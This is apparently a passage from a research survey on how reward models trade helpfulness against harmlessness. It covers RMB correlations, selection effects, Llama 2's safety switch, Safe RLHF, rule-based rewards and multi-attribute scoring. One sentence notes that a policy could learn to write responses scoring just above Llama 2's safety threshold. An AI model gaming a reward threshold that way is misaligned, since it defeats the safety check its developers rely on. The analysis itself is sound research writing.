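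Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated this experiment on the same data, using small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained 18 reward models on helpfulness, 18 on harmlessness and 18 on both. They conclude that the mixed models often do worse than the specialised ones, but their results on XSTest's harmful and safe prompts suggest a different reading. The last column gives the two kinds of prompt equal weight.

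| Trained on | Should refuse | Should answer | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Reward models specialised for harmlessness nearly always prefer the refusal, whether the prompt is safe or harmful, and those specialised for helpfulness nearly always prefer the answer. In each column, a specialised model scores higher than the mixed models, but only the mixed models have learned when a refusal is the better response.

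Tanwar and Atanasova measure what mixed training loses by calculating behavioural retention, the share of test items answered correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also gets right. When the specialists have opposite tendencies, one or the other is right almost every time, so retention is nearly equal to the mixed model's accuracy. On the XSTest prompts that call for refusal, for example, retention is 0.86 and accuracy is 86.1%.

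Mixed training made the models worse at handling dangerous requests. On RewardBench's pairs with such requests, the mixed models preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmlessness models. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models did only slightly worse than the helpfulness models, averaging about 50% compared with about 51%. Because both scores are so low, it's unclear whether the difference would also be small for more capable models.

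The paper also looks for the conflict inside the models. The 10% of neurons (the individual units of the network) most active for helpfulness and the 10% most active for harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

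Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two goals seem to use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, which is too close to zero to show a conflict.

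### RMB's correlation of −0.57

The best-known evidence that reward models are good at either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both, comes from RMB. Zhou and colleagues ranked ten of the top models on each goal, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness and last on harmlessness, while GPT-4o came first on harmlessness and seventh on helpfulness.

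Ten models are few. Two unrelated rankings of ten would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 9% of the time.

The ten models are also not quite the top ten by overall score, since they include Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks thirteenth, instead of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks sixth. This is probably because the main results table omits the sixth-placed model's best-of-N score on helpfulness, which the paper gives elsewhere as 0.627. With the correct ten models, the correlation strengthens to −0.67, and one this strong would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

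But across all 19 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is positive. It is +0.67 if each model's best-of-N and pairwise accuracies are averaged for each goal, and +0.55 with best-of-N accuracy alone, the measure used for the −0.57. The +0.67 figure depends slightly on what looks like a copying error. For the two Skywork critic models, the table lists the same harmlessness score under both measures (0.614 for one and 0.578 for the other), yet both models have a pairwise accuracy of at least 0.78 in every harm scenario. Without these two models, the +0.67 becomes +0.62.

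### How selection creates a trade-off

The correlation changes sign because the top ten were chosen by their overall score. If a model's accuracy is $h$ on helpfulness and $s$ on harmlessness, the covariance, which has the same sign as the ordinary correlation, is

$$\text{Cov}(h,s)=\tfrac14\big[\text{Var}(h+s)-\text{Var}(h-s)\big]$$

The correlation is therefore positive when models' total scores vary more than the gaps between their two scores, and negative when the gaps vary more. Across all 19 models, the standard deviation is 23 points for the best-of-N total and 8 for the gap. Among the top ten, it is still 8 for the gap but only 4 for the total, because the selection removed every model with a low total.

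Among models with nearly the same total score, a model that is ahead on one goal has to be behind on the other, as would happen with any two skills. If two abilities were unrelated and normally distributed, picking the better half of a large group by total score would produce a correlation of about −0.47 between them within that half.

The negative correlation between reward models' performance on helpfulness and on harmlessness fairly describes the choice developers faced in 2024, when the best reward model for helpfulness was mediocre on harmlessness. But it isn't evidence that improving a reward model on one goal makes it worse on the other.

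The positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores on RMB doesn't rule out a conflict between the two goals. It mostly reflects the difference between strong and weak models, which could hide a small one. RMB's harmlessness labels also reward useful guidance, so both halves of the benchmark partly test helpfulness.

Some language-model judges may also look worse on harmlessness than they are. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives no credit for neutral verdicts, which these judges sometimes returned, so a judge that detects harm but returns a neutral verdict scores the same as one that picks the harmful response. Discriminative models avoid this problem because they always return a score. Across the eight tested, helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of +0.19, but eight models are too few to show whether the two trade off, are unrelated or rise together.

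### Why one score needs an exchange rate

Even a reward model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness perfectly has to combine the two scores before it can be used to train a policy. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and such a model rates three responses from 0 to 10 on each goal.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions for picking it | 9 | 4 |
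| B: how such locks work, and how to find a locksmith | 6 | 7 |
| C: refusal | 1 | 10 |

If safety has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$, the combined scores are $9-5w$ for A, $6+w$ for B and $1+9w$ for C.

| Weight on safety | A | B | C | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7.00 | 6.40 | 4.60 | A |
| 0.55 | 6.25 | 6.55 | 5.95 | B |
| 0.70 | 5.50 | 6.70 | 7.30 | C |

A scores highest when the weight on safety is below 0.5, and C, the refusal, scores highest when it is above 0.625. B, the compromise, scores highest only in the narrow range between. If B's safety rating were 5 instead of 7, it would not score highest at any weight, even though it would still be safer than A and far more useful than C.

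An ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs also trades helpfulness against harmlessness at some rate, but nobody chose that rate. It depends on how many helpfulness and harmlessness pairs are in the training data and how the annotators resolved conflicts. Developers have tried several ways to control it.

### Separate reward models in Llama 2

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports that each model scored higher than the other on the test for its own goal. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. On Meta's safety test, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%, a difference of less than two points.

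During reinforcement learning, a rule decides which of the two scores counts:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is marked as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta uses the safety score for prompts that might draw out unsafe responses, and for any response that the safety model scores as very likely to be unsafe. In all other cases, it uses the helpfulness score. Meta then converts the chosen score to log-odds, rescales it and subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

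The rule replaces a fixed weight with a switch, so a safe recipe can't lose points for being less cautious than another safe recipe. The disadvantage is that the reward jumps at the threshold. If a response to an ordinary prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a safety score of 0.14, its reward in log-odds is −1.8. If a slight rewording raises the safety score to 0.16, the reward becomes +2.2. A policy could learn to write responses that score just above the safety threshold.

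For prompts marked as risky, only the safety model's score determines how a careful, informative response ranks against a flat refusal. Meta made helpfulness pairs about 10% of that model's training data, which improved its accuracy when both responses were safe.

### Safe RLHF and a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treat harm as a cost to keep below a limit. Annotators compare the same two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they don't have to decide which goal matters more. They also label each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $R$, and the other labels train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses:

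$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_2C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful response, and $l$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero. They fix the offset for each prompt, which ordinary preference training leaves undetermined, so a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe for every prompt.

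The policy should then earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a limit $b$. The method turns this into a single problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as the price of harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; E\big[R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\big(E\big[C(x,y)\big]-b\big)$$

Training alternates between updating the policy using the combined score $R-\lambda C$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. If the policy becomes too harmful, the penalty for harm increases until the policy changes.

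Training still weighs helpfulness against harm at every step, but the developer sets a limit on harm and the algorithm finds the weighting that meets it. Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to about 2.5%, while helpfulness also improved.

However, the limit applies to the average. In the lock example, suppose the average safety rating must be at least 6. The most helpful policy that meets this limit gives response B two-thirds of the time and response A, which has a safety rating of only 4, one-third of the time. Its average helpfulness is 7. Very safe responses to harmless prompts can also make up for a few dangerous responses to other prompts, so a developer who wants to rule out dangerous responses needs a limit on each response.

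### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) describes an OpenAI method that replaces human safety comparisons with written rules. Developers write simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user", and specify which should be true for each kind of request. A request for criminal instructions calls for a short refusal without a lecture, a message about self-harm calls for sympathy and a refusal to give methods, and a safe request calls for an answer.

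A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a response. The total reward adds these estimates, with weights $w_i$, to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To find the weights, the developers generate responses whose correct order follows from the rules, and minimise a loss that is zero only if each better response beats each worse one by at least a point:

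$$\max\{0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{worse}})-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\}$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores three responses to a request for criminal instructions. "Gives forbidden content" has weight −5 and "judges the user" has weight −1.5.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 3.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
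| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank these responses in the wrong order. With the rules added, every gap between their scores is more than a point, so the loss is zero. Training now weights harmlessness against helpfulness by whatever amount puts the responses in the order the rules require. Developers can change that order by rewriting a rule instead of collecting new comparisons.

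Mu and colleagues score a policy by the harmonic mean of how often it avoids unsafe responses and how often it avoids over-refusal. The policy trained with the rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human safety data. The method works best where developers can say in advance what a good response looks like. It inherits the errors of the language model that checks the statements.

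### Scoring several dimensions

Some reward models predict several ratings for a response, such as correctness, verbosity and safety, and then combine them. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings and uses a small additional network to set their weights for each prompt. Safety can then count for much more when someone asks about explosives than when someone asks for a poem.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains on the same 19 attributes but averages them with equal weights. Equal weights still set a trade-off between safety and the other attributes. If only one of the 19 attributes concerned safety, it would have a weight of about 5%. The model also samples many scores for each response and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. Skipping the 30% of RMB lists with the most uncertain scores raised its best-of-N accuracy from 65.7% to 72.2% on helpfulness and from 61.2% to 68.2% on harmlessness. A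 developer could have people judge the skipped cases.

Separate ratings also make it possible to test each dimension on its own. Huo and colleagues' MRMBench trains classifiers on reward models' internal states and reports an accuracy for each of six dimensions. The easy version has two labels per dimension, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a middle one.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
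|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 73.5 | 63.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 74.5 |

UltraRM has the highest helpfulness accuracy in the study but ties with another model for the lowest harmlessness accuracy, at 54.5%. The identical scores suggest that both classifiers learned nothing useful about harm and predicted the more common label every time. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an ordinary chatbot, reached 78.1% on harmlessness.

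Across the 11 reward models in the study, the rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness on the easy version is −0.23, but it rises to +0.40 without UltraRM and RM-Gemma. GPM-LLaMA ranks first on harmlessness and third on helpfulness, so one model can represent both well. UltraRM is probably weak because its training data contains little about safety, which would fit its poor results on RewardBench's dangerous requests.

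MRMBench can't show how a reward model resolves a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because its examples of each come from different data sets. To find out which dimensions matter for a particular score, Huo and colleagues average the reward model's internal states for labelled examples into a few reference points per dimension, then measure how close its internal state for a new response is to each. They take a short distance as a sign that the reward model relies on that dimension. Using these distances to judge how much to trust each reward improved a trained policy's AlpacaEval win rate by 5.2 points. But a short distance only suggests that the reward model relies on a dimension, because two internal states can be close together for reasons that don't affect the score.

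### Is the trade-off smaller in stronger reward models?

Recent results show little sign of a trade-off, but they don't establish that it has shrunk. *S2J* (2025), a paper on training language models as judges, reports RMB results for five models with 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 76.6 |
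| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.5 | 73.2 |
| RRM-7B | 68.6 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.8 | 60.2 |

The two rankings of the five models differ only in the order of the top two, which gives a rank correlation of +0.9. One would expect this from the full RMB results, because the five models were not selected for a high total.

*Diffusion Reward Models* reports that its models' best-of-N scores for helpfulness and harmlessness differ by less than 5 points on average, and presents this balance as an advantage over other reward models. The gap in pairwise accuracy is larger, at 80.8% for helpfulness and 74.0% for harmlessness. Eight of the 19 models in the original RMB study already had best-of-N gaps below 5 points, including Tulu-v2.5-13B, which scored poorly on both goals. The two halves of RMB also contain different prompts, so equal scores don't mean that a model is equally good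 at both.

A better test would train reward models of several sizes on the same data while varying the share of safety pairs, then measure how much helpfulness accuracy each size loses for a given gain on safety. Bai and colleagues' early finding that larger models work well with more data mixtures is still the most direct evidence that the conflict shrinks with scale. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models are too small to be good evidence about current ones.

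### Reporting both goals

Averaging a reward model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores hides how well it does on each and imposes a weighting that readers may disagree with. Publishing both scores avoids this and lets readers rule out any model that another model beats on both. In RMB's best-of-N results, this leaves five of the 19 models.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5 | 51.8 |
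| Eurus-RM-7B | 67.9 | 54.3 |
| Mistral Large | 67.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 68.2 |

The table shows the trade-off in choosing one model over another. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o lowers helpfulness by 6.6 points and raises harmlessness by 16.4 points. The table does not show whether the two abilities conflict, because in any list made this way, one column must rise as the other falls.

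A developer can set a minimum score for one goal and choose the model that meets it and does best on the other. With a minimum of 55% on harmlessness, the most helpful model is Mistral Large, and with 60% it is Qwen2-72B. The minimum should apply separately to dangerous requests and to safe ones that sound dangerous.

Reports should also give margins of error. With about 2,100 helpfulness lists, each score has a standard error of about one point. Eurus scores 0.1 points higher than Mistral Large on helpfulness, which is far too little to justify scoring 4 points lower on harmlessness.
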